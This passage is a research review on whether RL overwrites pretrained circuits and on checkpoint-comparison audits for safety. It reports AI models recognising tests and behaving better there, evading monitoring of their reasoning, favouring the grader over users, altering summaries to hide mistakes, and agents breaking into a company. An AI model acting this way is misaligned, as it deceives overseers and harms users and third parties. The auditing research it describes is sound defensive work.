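Ord takes 10,000 tokens as a reasonable length for an attempt by an early reasoning model, and 1 million for a long agent task. The reward then supplies at most 0.0001 bits per token for the reasoning model and 0.000001 for the agent.

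Now suppose that a developer spends as much compute on RL as on pretraining with 10 trillion tokens. By the 10NT formula, this pays for 6 trillion tokens of attempts:

| | Attempts | Information, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, at 3 bits per token | – | 30 trillion bits |
| RL, 10,000 tokens per attempt | 600 million | 600 million bits |
| RL, 1 million tokens per attempt | 6 million | 6 million bits |

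Even if RL used as much compute as pretraining, its rewards would carry at most 1/50,000 as much information as the pretraining text. This suggests that the model would still get most of its knowledge from pretraining.

It does not rule out RL building new mechanisms. An attention head that reads from a residual stream of 4,096 entries might have about 2.1 million weights. Specifying each weight to 16 bits would take about 34 million bits, so 600 million bits could specify about 18 such heads from scratch. A useful head probably needs far fewer bits, because many different settings of its weights would work. The 5.3 million bits that Thinking Machines estimated for DeepSeek-R1-Zero may already be enough for some new circuits.

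Ord raises several objections to his own argument. His figures are upper limits, and a model may learn much less from either kind of training. Partial credit can supply more than one bit per attempt. The information also varies in value, since whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant to the task, while much web text is of little use.

The one-bit limit also doesn't count information an agent reads during an attempt. If a program's output or a web page contains something the model couldn't have predicted, reinforcing the successful attempts can teach the model about it.

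The board-game system AlphaZero is a further reason for caution, because it developed all of its mechanisms through self-play, without human games to imitate. The comparison with language models is imperfect because AlphaZero also learned from the results of a search at each move, which supply much more information than the outcome of the game.

Ord thinks RL succeeds by teaching narrow skills in great depth, while adding little breadth. If so, RL is most likely to change the mechanisms for subjects that developers train on, such as mathematics and programming. Findings about how a base model handles unrelated subjects should hold for longer.

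### What RL scaling laws predict

Khatri and colleagues fit a curve to a model's success rate R as RL compute C increases:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

R₀ is the starting success rate, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Suppose the success rate starts at 20 per cent, the ceiling is 60 per cent, C_mid is 10,000 GPU-hours and B is 1. The model then reaches 40 per cent after 10,000 GPU-hours, 50 per cent after 30,000 and 56 per cent after 90,000.

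The curve was tested on an 8-billion-parameter model trained for 7,400 steps, which took 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first half of the run closely predicted the second half.

An RL run's ceiling depends on more than the base model. In one comparison, computing the final layer in 32-bit precision raised the ceiling from 52 to 61 per cent. A low ceiling in one run is therefore weak evidence that the base model lacks the mechanisms to do better.

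The curve predicts only test performance. A model's weights can keep changing after its success rate levels off, so continuing RL well past that point could still alter a circuit. Performance can also rise predictably without gradual change inside the model.

### The chess study

Shen and colleagues used chess to study the whole sequence of pretraining, SFT and RL in models small enough to train many times. They pretrained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, on up to about 52 billion tokens of human games. Each move takes four tokens, which give the piece, its starting square, its destination and any special case such as check.

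SFT then taught the models to reason in chess moves. A pretrained 200-million-parameter model sampled possible continuations from each puzzle's position. The researchers arranged these continuations as a tree and wrote out its branches in order. The models learned to write out branches in this way and then choose the best line. RL then trained them on puzzles with GRPO, giving a reward of 1 only if every move in the solution was correct.

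The main RL experiments used models of four sizes, from 20 million to 680 million parameters. For each size, the researchers started RL from checkpoints with different amounts of pretraining, which gave 36 combinations. This let them study how best to divide a fixed amount of compute between pretraining and RL.

When the compute budget is small, nearly all of it should go to pretraining. For the 20-million-parameter model, the RL share that gave the best accuracy rose from 5 to 32 per cent of total compute as the budget grew. A law fitted to all four model sizes puts the best RL share at about 20 per cent at the budget where the 50-million-parameter model becomes the best choice, and at about 28 per cent where the 680-million-parameter model does. The exact percentages are uncertain because predicted accuracy hardly changes near the best split, but the upward trend is more robust.

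These shares apply to accuracy with one attempt per puzzle. When the models had 16 attempts, more pretraining often helped more than more RL.

The fitted law also describes how the stages interact:

$$R = f(L) + g(N, T)\left(\log_{10} C_{\text{RL}} - \log_{10} C_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

Here L is the model's loss after pretraining, T is now the number of pretraining tokens, and C_ref is a reference amount of RL compute. The first term, f(L), is the accuracy the model reaches with that amount, and g is the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute. A lower pretraining loss predicted higher accuracy after RL, and models with more pretraining data improved faster. The absolute rank correlation between loss and accuracy rose from 0.93 to 0.99 as the reference amount increased from 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ operations.

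More RL therefore didn't make pretraining matter less. This correlation is only indirect evidence that mechanisms persist. If RL gradually replaced everything from pretraining, we might expect the base model to lose its influence, but a good base model could also help RL build better replacements.

### Correct moves that were nearly absent before RL

Shen and colleagues also examined how RL changed the probability of each legal move in a 50-million-parameter model. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the SFT model already favoured. On harder puzzles, it more often raised a correct move from below 5 per cent probability into the top three, but it also more often strengthened a wrong move while the correct one stayed outside the top three.

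On one hard puzzle, the pretrained model gave a wrong move a probability of about 95 per cent. SFT spread the probability over many moves but left the correct one unlikely, and RL then made the correct move the most likely.

This result rules out the simplest version of the claim that RL only sharpens existing preferences. Pure sharpening would raise every move's probability to the same power and rescale:

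$$\pi_{\text{RL}}(a) \propto \pi_{\text{SFT}}(a)^{\alpha}$$

Sharpening with α = 2 would change the probabilities of three moves from 60, 30 and 10 per cent to 78, 20 and 2 per cent. It can't change their order, so it could never make the least likely move the most likely.

The researchers fitted this relation at several points during RL. An R² of 1 would mean that sharpening explains the change completely:

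| Comparison | Fitted α | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model to SFT model | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| SFT model to RL step 50 | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| SFT model to RL step 100 | 1.03 | 0.63 |
| SFT model to RL step 250 | 1.07 | 0.60 |
| SFT model to RL step 500 | 1.06 | 0.57 |
| SFT model to RL step 750 | 1.13 | 0.56 |

The fit worsened throughout RL, though more slowly later on. By this measure, SFT rearranged the model's preferences more than 750 steps of RL did. Some of the mismatch may be noise, because the researchers estimated the probabilities from 128 samples of reasoning per puzzle. They didn't report how well two estimates for the same model agree. The fit also covers every legal move, including those that neither model would play.

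The term "nearly absent" also overstates the rarity of a move with a probability just below 5 per cent. A move with a 4 per cent probability would appear at least once in 16 attempts about 48 per cent of the time. Such moves appeared often enough for RL to reward them, so their rise doesn't require a new mechanism.

The models' written reasoning suggests that RL mostly improved how they chose among candidate moves. They considered more alternatives and better moves, but they didn't look further ahead and still had trouble finding long solutions. This is consistent with the models making better use of a search procedure they learned in SFT. But the researchers did not examine activations or circuits, so the circuits that evaluate moves could have changed a great deal.

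Chess also differs from language in ways that could affect the result. The chess vocabulary has only 81 tokens, and every puzzle has one correct solution. Shen and colleagues found similar links between pretraining and RL performance when they trained the 1-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, but they didn't repeat the analysis of individual choices in that setting.

### Two other models of the training stages

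In a controlled study of pretraining, mid-training and RL cited by Shen and colleagues, Charlie Zhang, Graham Neubig and Xiang Yue (2025) found that the gains from RL depend on how much room for improvement pretraining leaves and on how hard the tasks are. An RL run on problems that a base model can nearly solve may therefore be a poor guide to RL on harder ones.

In *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines*, Patel, Confavreux and colleagues (2026) replace the language model with a much simpler system whose learning they can describe with equations. Pretraining learns features from unlabelled data, and SFT and RL then train a single layer that uses them. As the total compute budget grows, the best share for RL first rises and then falls, whereas in chess it rises steadily, so there is no general reason to expect the best RL share to keep rising.

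Patel and colleagues hold the features in this model fixed after pretraining. They assume persistence, so their allocation results can't be evidence for it.

A second version is more informative because RL can change the pretrained skills themselves. RL improves the skills that the task uses, while the unused ones deteriorate slightly at first and then largely survive. But each skill in this version has its own weights, so improving one can't directly overwrite another. In a language model, many skills share the same weights, so the unused ones could deteriorate more.

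### Training that mixes the stages

When we ask what survives RL, we assume that there is a checkpoint before RL and another after it. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that makes the boundary between the two stages less clear, because it uses the same objective throughout training and changes only the mixture of data.

Pretraining and SFT raise the probability of given text. To treat RL the same way, the researchers train the model to imitate its own successful answers. Each correct answer gets a weight of one divided by the success rate, and each wrong answer gets zero. If four of sixteen attempts succeed, each of the four has a weight of 4. The model can then train on these answers and ordinary text in the same batch.

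They tested this on a 124-million-parameter model with reasoning puzzles and a 760-million-parameter model with mathematics. In the smaller model, mixing the mid-training data into pretraining preserved general abilities better than training on it afterwards. For the larger model, they drew up to 5 per cent of the tokens during RL from mid-training data. The model's loss on held-out text of the same kind fell below the starting model's, but rose when the stages were kept separate. Accuracy in mathematics was about the same for all the mixtures. Penalising departures from the starting model did not give the same combination of benefits.

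Mixing earlier training data into RL may help mechanisms persist, because the model still has to use them. If an update damages a circuit the model needs to predict that data, later updates can repair it. However, the experiments measured only loss and test scores, so they don't rule out that the model kept its abilities but used different circuits.

Mixing ordinary text into reinforcement learning also weakens the information argument. If 5 per cent of the tokens are ordinary text at 3 bits each, and the rest belong to attempts of 10,000 tokens, the text could supply about 1,600 times as much information as the rewards. Much of that information would repeat what the model already knows, but the total would no longer be limited to one bit per attempt.

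A base model still exists in these experiments because the model's own answers enter the mixture only after an initial period of pretraining. If developers introduced those answers gradually from early on, no single checkpoint would separate pretraining from RL, and researchers would have to follow a mechanism through the whole run. Cursor already uses feedback from real users to release improved checkpoints of some models several times a day.

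### The case for persistence and the case for a break

The training process does not change when RL compute reaches pretraining compute, so a sudden loss of pretrained mechanisms at that point is unlikely. It is harder to predict whether small changes to these mechanisms will level off or keep adding up.

The best reason to expect changes to the model's mechanisms to level off is that RL rewards a model for using abilities it already has. A model that solves programming tasks still needs to understand the instructions, remember which value belongs to which variable and write valid code. Nothing in training favors replacing mechanisms that already do these jobs well. On-policy updates also tend to be small, and longer attempts use more compute without adding updates.

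The argument that persistence will fail is that RL can produce behavior the original model almost never showed, even though each update rewards something the current model already does. Suppose that solving a problem takes three unusual moves and the model makes each of them 5 per cent of the time. It then finds the solution once in 8,000 attempts. If RL on easier problems raises the first move to 90 per cent, the rate becomes about one in 440. Raising the second move to 90 per cent as well makes it about one in 25.

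A mechanism could change in the same way. A head might take on a slightly different role at each stage, until its original description no longer fits. A longer run in the spectral study by Zhang, Yu and colleagues hints at this. After more than 4,000 steps, the part of the update along the starting model's main directions fell well short of the full update.

Existing mechanisms may also become unnecessary, for example if the model learns to write out its intermediate results. These mechanisms might then survive unused, as the unneeded skills did in Patel and colleagues' model, or later updates might overwrite them.

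The evidence favours persistence for general language abilities, at least over the lengths of RL that researchers have studied. The evidence for persistence is much weaker for mechanisms that RL trains directly. It is weaker still for Composer 2.5 and similar models, because continued pretraining can teach a model a great deal of new information before RL begins.

### The measurement that would decide

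The two cases predict different curves of internal change against RL steps. One way to draw such a curve is to find a mechanism M₀ in the base model, search again for the mechanism Mₜ that does the same task after t steps of RL, and compare the effects of ablating them:

$$P(t) = \frac{\text{drop in accuracy at step } t \text{ from ablating } M_0}{\text{drop in accuracy at step } t \text{ from ablating } M_t}$$

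If ablating the original heads lowers accuracy by 30 points and ablating the same number of newly found heads lowers it by 40, P is 0.75. A value near 1 means that the old heads still matter as much as the new ones. These invented results show what the curve might look like:

| RL steps | Levels off | Slow erosion | Break |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 2,000 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
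| 8,000 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| 32,000 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.30 |

Even the 2,000-step extension of the run by Du, Tang and colleagues would be too short to decide between the three possibilities, which are almost impossible to tell apart at that point.

A useful test would need a constant learning rate and tasks that stay hard enough for the model to keep improving. Otherwise, measured change in the mechanisms might level off only because the model had stopped learning. Researchers would also need to repeat the circuit search at each checkpoint to measure the noise, and ablate random heads for comparison. They should follow at least one mechanism that the RL tasks use and one that they don't. If only the first changed, the change would probably come from what the model was learning, whereas similar changes in both would suggest general drift. Plotting the results against the number of updates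 as well as compute would show whether long attempts had inflated RL's share of compute.

Researchers could start with the chess models that Shen and colleagues have released, which take relatively little compute to train. Running 2,000 steps of RL on the 50-million-parameter model takes about 160 GPU-hours, so 32,000 steps would take roughly 2,600 at the same rate. Researchers would first have to find a suitable mechanism in the pretrained model, such as one that tracks where each piece stands, and then check whether it still performs the same function as RL continues.

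## What checkpoint comparisons have found in audits

A developer that saves checkpoints during training can compare them before release to look for changes that matter for safety. The audit only has to find a relevant change and then test whether it affects behaviour, without explaining everything that training changed.

### Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025), the safety report published with that model, includes a detailed audit of this kind. The audit concerns evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test will look safer in evaluations than it is in ordinary use.

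Anthropic trained an SAE on the middle layer of a checkpoint from partway through post-training and confirmed that it worked about equally well on other checkpoints. The researchers then ranked the SAE's latents by how much their average activation increased between an early post-training checkpoint and the final model.

On all four misalignment tests, a latent for "fake or suspicious content" was among the ten that had increased most, and on two it had increased more than any other. One of these two tests used honeypots, which are invented scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave. For this test, Anthropic measured the latent only on the prompts, so the increase can't be a reaction to the model's own remarks about being tested. The latent changed little on ordinary documents. But the honeypots closely resembled scenarios from the model's training, so some of the increase may come from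 familiarity with this kind of text.

Anthropic also exaggerated the difference between two models by changing the scores, ℓ, that they give to each possible next token:

$$\ell_{\text{amplified}} = \ell_{\text{final}} + \alpha\,(\ell_{\text{final}} - \ell_{\text{earlier}})$$

If a token's score rose from 1 to 2 between the models, setting α to 1 raises it to 3. The amplified model described the honeypots as tests more often, and often did so earlier in its answer.

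To check causation, Anthropic steered the final model away from 14 directions related to evaluation awareness. Four were latents from the checkpoint comparison. The other ten came from further searches and from pairs of prompts such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario".

| Test | Answers that mention a test, without steering | Misaligned actions, without steering | Misaligned actions, with steering | Misaligned actions by the older Claude Sonnet 4 |
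|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | Up to 8–9% | About 11% |
| 50 research sabotage prompts | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not reported |

Steering with ten random latents at the same strength produced no misaligned actions on the honeypots, so disturbing the model does not by itself explain the result. This control suits the SAE latents better than the directions from pairs of prompts, which had different lengths. The effect is also small, since most directions caused misaligned actions on five honeypots or fewer, and some on none.

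The same steering had a larger effect on the earlier checkpoint, where some directions raised the misalignment rate above Claude Sonnet 4's. A direction can therefore keep its meaning during post-training while its effect on behaviour changes. Anthropic concludes that evaluation awareness accounts for some, but not all, of the model's improvement on these tests.

Anthropic suspects that the model could already recognise tests near the start of post-training and that this ability then became more prominent. If so, post-training strengthened an existing mechanism rather than creating a new one, but the audit did not include the base model. The researchers found no increase in latents for deception or secrecy, though they warn that this doesn't rule out deception.

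Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) describes using SAE features and other interpretability methods in the alignment assessment. In the card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), Anthropic examined how post-training affected "transgressive actions". *White-Box Interpretability*, an unofficial summary of the Mythos card, lists among its limitations that a feature's effects can change during post-training, which matches the Sonnet 4.5 result. Anthropic reports that the internal representations of the more recent Claude Sonnet 5 largely distinguish evaluations from real use, but that evaluation awareness has so far had only modest effects on behaviour.

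### A toxic persona in GPT-4o

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the internal change that caused it.

Training on bad advice about almost any single subject had the same effect. When GPT-4o was trained on incorrect advice about car maintenance and then asked for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank, running a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

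The team trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on text from GPT-4o's pretraining data, then applied it to GPT-4o before and after the fine-tuning. They ranked the latents by how much their activation increased on 44 test prompts, steered with each of the top 1,000, and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. The strongest was a "toxic persona" latent, which is most active on web text that quotes morally questionable characters. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed such answers.

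The persona feature therefore seems to predate the fine-tuning, since it is active on the kind of text used in pretraining and the original model's later layers already respond to its direction. A reinforcement learning experiment also supports this. When Wang and colleagues rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for incorrect answers, it also became broadly misaligned. Because a reward carries so little information, they suggest that training may have drawn on a representation the model already had.

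This argument has two gaps. An SAE trained on pretraining text could easily miss an entirely new persona. The steering test used the chat version of GPT-4o, so it doesn't show how the base model would respond.

Even so, an audit of the base model could probably find the toxic persona, but it couldn't show whether later training would activate it. Any model trained on enough fiction is likely to have features for villains, so their presence alone is no reason to reject a base model. Auditing the base model is more useful for identifying latents to monitor at later checkpoints.

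Monitoring latents can reveal a problem before it appears in the model's answers. When only 5 per cent of the training examples were bad, the toxic persona latent was already much more active, although the model's misalignment score was zero. The score rose only when bad examples reached 25 per cent of the health data or 75 per cent of the code data. The latent was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding problems. That model scored zero on the main misalignment test but was more deceptive in other tests.

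In this study, the latent separated every misaligned model from every aligned one. The team had found the latent through a ranking that used nine of those misaligned models, which makes the result weaker evidence than a test on entirely new models would be.

Auditors often don't know which behaviour to look for, so Wang and colleagues repeated the ranking with only the fine-tuning data and no misalignment prompts. The toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still in the top 100, so someone reading the list could have noticed them. Checking whether they cause the unwanted behaviour would still require a test for that behaviour.

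*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) refines the ranking so that changes due only to the subject of the training data cancel out. The researchers then pick latents by hand from the top 200 for each subject, favoring those whose descriptions mention harmful content, deception or mockery. Picking latents this way works for a known problem but could easily miss an unfamiliar one.

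### Traces of narrow fine-tuning on unrelated text

Some comparisons can reveal what a model learned even when no prompt relates to it. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (October 2025) tests a method called the Activation Difference Lens on 33 models. Researchers had fine-tuned each model to have a known peculiarity, such as a false belief about baking, a habit of giving risky financial advice, or a secret word.

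The method runs 10,000 ordinary web texts through the model before and after fine-tuning and averages the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens:

$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{10{,}000}\sum_{x}\left(h_j^{\text{tuned}}(x) - h_j^{\text{start}}(x)\right)$$

where j is the position of the token. The texts have nothing to do with the fine-tuning, yet the average difference often reveals its subject. When the researchers translated the differences into tokens, 20 to 80 per cent of the top 20 were relevant, depending on the model. They also added the differences to the fine-tuned model's activations. A model trained on risky financial advice then answered a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with a pitch for high-growth stocks.

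To measure how useful this information is, the researchers gave it to an automated investigator based on GPT-5, which had to work out what each model had been fine-tuned to do. A grader model scored its answers from 1 to 5. An answer generally had to identify only the broad subject to score 2, and had to include details to score higher.

| Investigator | Scored at least 2 | Scored at least 4 |
|---|---|---|
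| With activation differences, no questions to the models | 82% | 24% |
| With activation differences, up to 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| Without activation differences, up to 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

The investigator that wasn't given the differences still saw unsteered answers to the same prompts the researchers used for steering, so the comparison is reasonably fair. But 20 of the 33 models had learned false facts from synthetic documents, so the averages mostly reflect that kind of training.

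### Why these test models are too easy

The trace seems to be a form of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can lower its loss by representing "baking" all the time, even at the start of an unrelated text. To test this, the researchers replaced the fine-tuned model's activation along the average difference with the starting model's value:

$$\tilde h = h^{\text{tuned}} + \hat\delta\left(\hat\delta \cdot (h^{\text{start}} - h^{\text{tuned}})\right)$$

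where δ̂ is the average difference scaled to length 1. In all three models tested, this made predictions worse on the fine-tuning data. In two of the three, it made them better on ordinary web text, as overfitting would predict. The third, a Gemma model, was sensitive to any replacement of this kind.

Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data weakened the trace, clearly so even when only 4,000 web texts were added to 40,000 fine-tuning documents. With equal amounts of each, the investigator's average score no longer exceeded 2 in any setting. The models, especially the Llama model, also learned the false facts less well, which may explain part of the weakening.

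Real post-training covers many subjects and has many aims, so it does little to make the model represent any one subject constantly. The method found little or no trace of ordinary chat training. The trace of narrow fine-tuning remained visible even when the researchers compared the fine-tuned chat model with its base model, where the difference also includes the effects of all the chat training.

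Averaging over unrelated text makes constant changes easier to detect than conditional ones. If narrow training adds 5 units along one direction on every text, the average difference is 5. If broad post-training instead creates a harmful behaviour that adds 5 units on one text in 10,000, the average difference is 0.0005, which would be lost among thousands of other changes. A high success rate on narrowly fine-tuned models is therefore weak evidence that the method would find such conditional behaviour.

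The Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit involved a real post-training run, but Anthropic used prompts that activated the relevant latents. On random chat questions, the latents that increased most mainly represented conversation format. The researchers needed existing tests for misalignment to find evaluation awareness.

### Delta-Crosscoder for small changes

A narrow change can also be too small for an ordinary crosscoder, which gains more from describing the many features that both models share. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, add a term to the loss that rewards the dictionary for predicting the difference itself:

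$$L_\Delta = \left\| \left(h^{\text{tuned}} - h^{\text{start}}\right) - \sum_{j \in N} f_j\left(d_j^{\text{tuned}} - d_j^{\text{start}}\right) \right\|^2$$

N is the 80 per cent of latents that the researchers reserve for differences between the models. The other 20 per cent represent what the models share and can't contribute to this prediction. About a tenth of the training text consists of answers that one of the two models wrote to general prompts. The crosscoder trains on both models' activations on each answer, which focuses training on text where the models are likely to differ.

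Kassem and colleagues tested ten fine-tuned models of 1 to 9 billion parameters and examined the three latents most specific to each. In all ten models, at least one latent passed their causal checks. An earlier crosscoder with designated shared latents succeeded on six models, and BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded on at most five. The training text included the fine-tuning data by default. An outside auditor might not have that data, but leaving it out did not noticeably change the results.

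One of the fine-tuned models had learned the false claim that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F. The starting model rejected the claim, but endorsed it after the researchers added the latent's direction. The researchers had invented the claim for the fine-tuning, so the starting model presumably didn't already believe it. Successful steering therefore shows that a model's later layers can respond to a direction, but not that the model already used it. The same limit applies to the toxic persona, so its activity on web text is better evidence that the feature existed before fine-tuning.

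When Kassem and colleagues compared two identical copies of a Llama model, the crosscoder found no latents specific to either. This check is useful but easy to pass, because the copies don't differ at all. A harder control would compare two versions that were each trained on harmless, varied text. The ten test models are also the same artificial kinds used in the activation difference study. Delta-Crosscoder performed about as well as the simpler activation difference method on false facts and emergent misalignment, and less well on the model that had learned a preference for cats from number sequences. It has not yet been shown to find a narrow change within a broad training run.

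### Comparing models when no earlier checkpoint is available

Companies and governments often have access only to a model's final weights. An auditor can then compare it with a model from another developer.

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, did this with a dedicated-feature crosscoder. Because the models divide text into different tokens, they first matched up passages of text. They made two comparisons:

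| Model | Compared with | Latent found | Effect of steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | More propaganda in one direction, less censorship in the other |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B | American exceptionalism | Claims of American superiority |
| GPT-OSS-20B | DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Refusal on copyright grounds | More refusals in one direction, fewer in the other |
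| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | GPT-OSS-20B | Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | As in Qwen3-8B |

Steering tests give good causal evidence about these latents. Without steering, Qwen refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Steering it away from the party latent produced a more truthful answer. Translating that direction into Llama and steering with it had almost no effect across 30 prompts. Strengthening the copyright latent made GPT-OSS refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Weakening it removed refusals, but the model then mostly invented text instead of reproducing the copyrighted work.

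The copyright latent is the best evidence that the method can find something unexpected, because Jiralerspong and Bricken did not know about GPT-OSS's copyright behaviour in advance. By contrast, earlier research had led them to look for political latents.

Most of the latents reserved for one model did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour, and Anthropic notes that a single comparison can surface thousands of them. The results also vary between training runs. Across three random seeds, the party latent appeared every time, but the American exceptionalism latent appeared only twice. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore recommend using the method for screening, followed by causal tests. Comparing unrelated models also can't show which training stage produced a difference, or whether post-training produced it at all.

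### Harm that both models share

Comparing two models can't reveal a harmful property that is equally strong in both and active in the same situations. Jiralerspong and Bricken, for example, found the party latent in Qwen3-8B and in DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B by comparing each with an American model. If they had compared the two Chinese models with each other, the crosscoder could have treated the latent as shared, and an auditor who read only the differences would have missed it.

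The same problem arises between checkpoints of one model. Wang and colleagues found that an internal OpenAI version of GPT-4o without safety training sometimes suggested suicide to a vulnerable user before they fine-tuned it on bad advice. Comparing the model before and after fine-tuning would show whether this behaviour had become more common, but would not reveal it if its frequency had stayed the same.

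Comparing a model with an earlier checkpoint can reveal only harm that developed after that checkpoint. The Claude Sonnet 4.5 comparison started from an early post-training checkpoint, so it would miss anything the model had learned by then and kept unchanged. Starting from the base model would expose changes from early post-training, but could still miss a harmful association learned from the pretraining data if it was the same in both models. To find such an association, auditors would have to test the final model's behaviour directly or search its features without limiting the search to those that changed.

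## Which checkpoint an audit or a safety argument should examine

Auditors can examine a single checkpoint or compare two. Each option reveals different things about the model, and most outsiders can use only one or two of these options.

| What the auditor examines | What it can reveal | What it misses | Cost | Who has access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Mechanisms from pretraining that later models may inherit | New triggers, new mechanisms and the behaviour of the finished assistant | One detailed study, plus a check on each descendant | Anyone, if the developer publishes the base weights |
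| SFT checkpoint | What imitation training added | Everything that preference training and RL change | Low, if the developer saved it | The public for a few open families, such as Olmo 3 |
| Checkpoints during RL | When a problem begins, and signs of it that later disappear | Problems that leave no sign at any saved checkpoint | Repeated tests throughout the run | The developer and any assessors it admits |
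| Released model | How the model that people use behaves | Where a problem came from, and anything the model hides during tests | A full set of tests, often in a short time before release | Anyone can test its answers, but few can inspect a closed model's activations |
| Difference between two checkpoints | What changed | Harm that both share | Running both models, and often training a dictionary | Whoever has both sets of weights |

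### One base model, many descendants

Developers often train several models from one base. After OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra over its behaviour in internal tests, it hoped to use the same base model for further RL runs, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. A study of that base model could inform audits of all the models trained from it.

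Suppose a full study of a mechanism takes 100 days, and checking whether the result holds in a descendant takes 15. Studying five descendants separately would take 500 days. Studying the base model and checking all five would take 175 days, plus 100 for each descendant in which the result doesn't hold. Starting with the base model would still take less time if the result didn't hold in three of the five, for a total of 475 days.

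How often a finding fails the check depends on the property being studied. In Llama 3.1, the truthfulness direction would probably pass, while the refusal direction would probably fail. A base model is also good for learning how a mechanism works, but it can't show how often the models trained from it will use that mechanism, so it is a poor basis for estimating how often the mechanism will cause harm.

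The SFT checkpoint is most useful as a control. If a mechanism is absent after SFT and present after RL, the auditor knows to investigate the RL stage. Comparing only the base model with the released model would not show which stage introduced the mechanism.

### Problems that begin during RL

A problem may be detectable during part of an RL run but not at the end. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, makes this argument about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues a misaligned goal. A scheming model can evade detection only if it is good at acting covertly and its reasoning is hard to interpret. If it acquires the goal before it meets both conditions, an audit of an earlier checkpoint could detect scheming that an audit of the final one would miss. But if scheming is undetectable from the start, examining more checkpoints won't help.

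*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) examines how a related tendency, reward-seeking, develops during a production RL run. A reward-seeking model aims for whatever the grader will score highly, even if the user wants something else. The study proposes that RL is the main cause, because working out what the grader will score highly reliably earns reward under almost any reward function. If so, models should become more sensitive to their beliefs about the grader as training continues.

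*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) summarises Apollo's joint work with OpenAI on reward-seeking. The researchers tested four checkpoints, from early to late in the RL run that developed the capabilities of OpenAI's o3. None had been through safety training. As RL progressed, models could increasingly favour the grader's preferences over users' instructions or the stated preferences of OpenAI's leaders.

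This is good evidence that RL can strengthen an unwanted tendency, but it comes from one run and doesn't show how the released o3 behaves. It also supports only part of the argument for intermediate checkpoints, because a tendency that keeps growing should still be visible at the end of the run. The study therefore doesn't show that RL hides the tendency, though later safety training might. If so, the last checkpoint before safety training would be especially worth keeping. The change in behaviour also doesn't show whether RL created a new mechanism or made more use of an old one. Researchers could investigate that by tracking the model's representation of the grader across the same four checkpoints.

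A simpler reason to examine models during development is that they can cause harm before release. OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught that incident, because it happened much earlier in development. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes another case, in which GPT-5.6 Sol altered summaries during training to cover up mistakes.

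Outsiders rarely get access to these checkpoints. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the terms of agreements OpenAI signed with four assessors in November 2026. METR can sample relevant checkpoints from OpenAI's largest RL run, and Apollo Research will get selected training checkpoints. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will analyse model internals, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but objects that these short pilots give much less than the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

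Which checkpoints an assessor examines matters because a problem may not last long. Suppose a developer saves 100 checkpoints and a problem is visible in only ten consecutive ones. An assessor who receives every twenty-fifth checkpoint has a 40 per cent chance of getting one that shows it.

### Why the released model still needs its own audit

A safety claim about a released model needs evidence from that model, because it is the one that acts. But this evidence can still be misleading. According to the system card that Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and, in some tests, was better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning. Apollo Research argues that outside evaluators should get deeper access, including to models' internals, partly because of evaluation awareness.

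Tests can also leave out situations in which a model fails. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model built for long tasks failed during limited internal use in ways that its pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new evaluations.

An audit should therefore use earlier checkpoints to decide what to look for, then test the released model for it. A developer that lets models use tools during training also needs safety evidence about the checkpoints that use those tools.

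### How a safety argument uses a mechanistic premise

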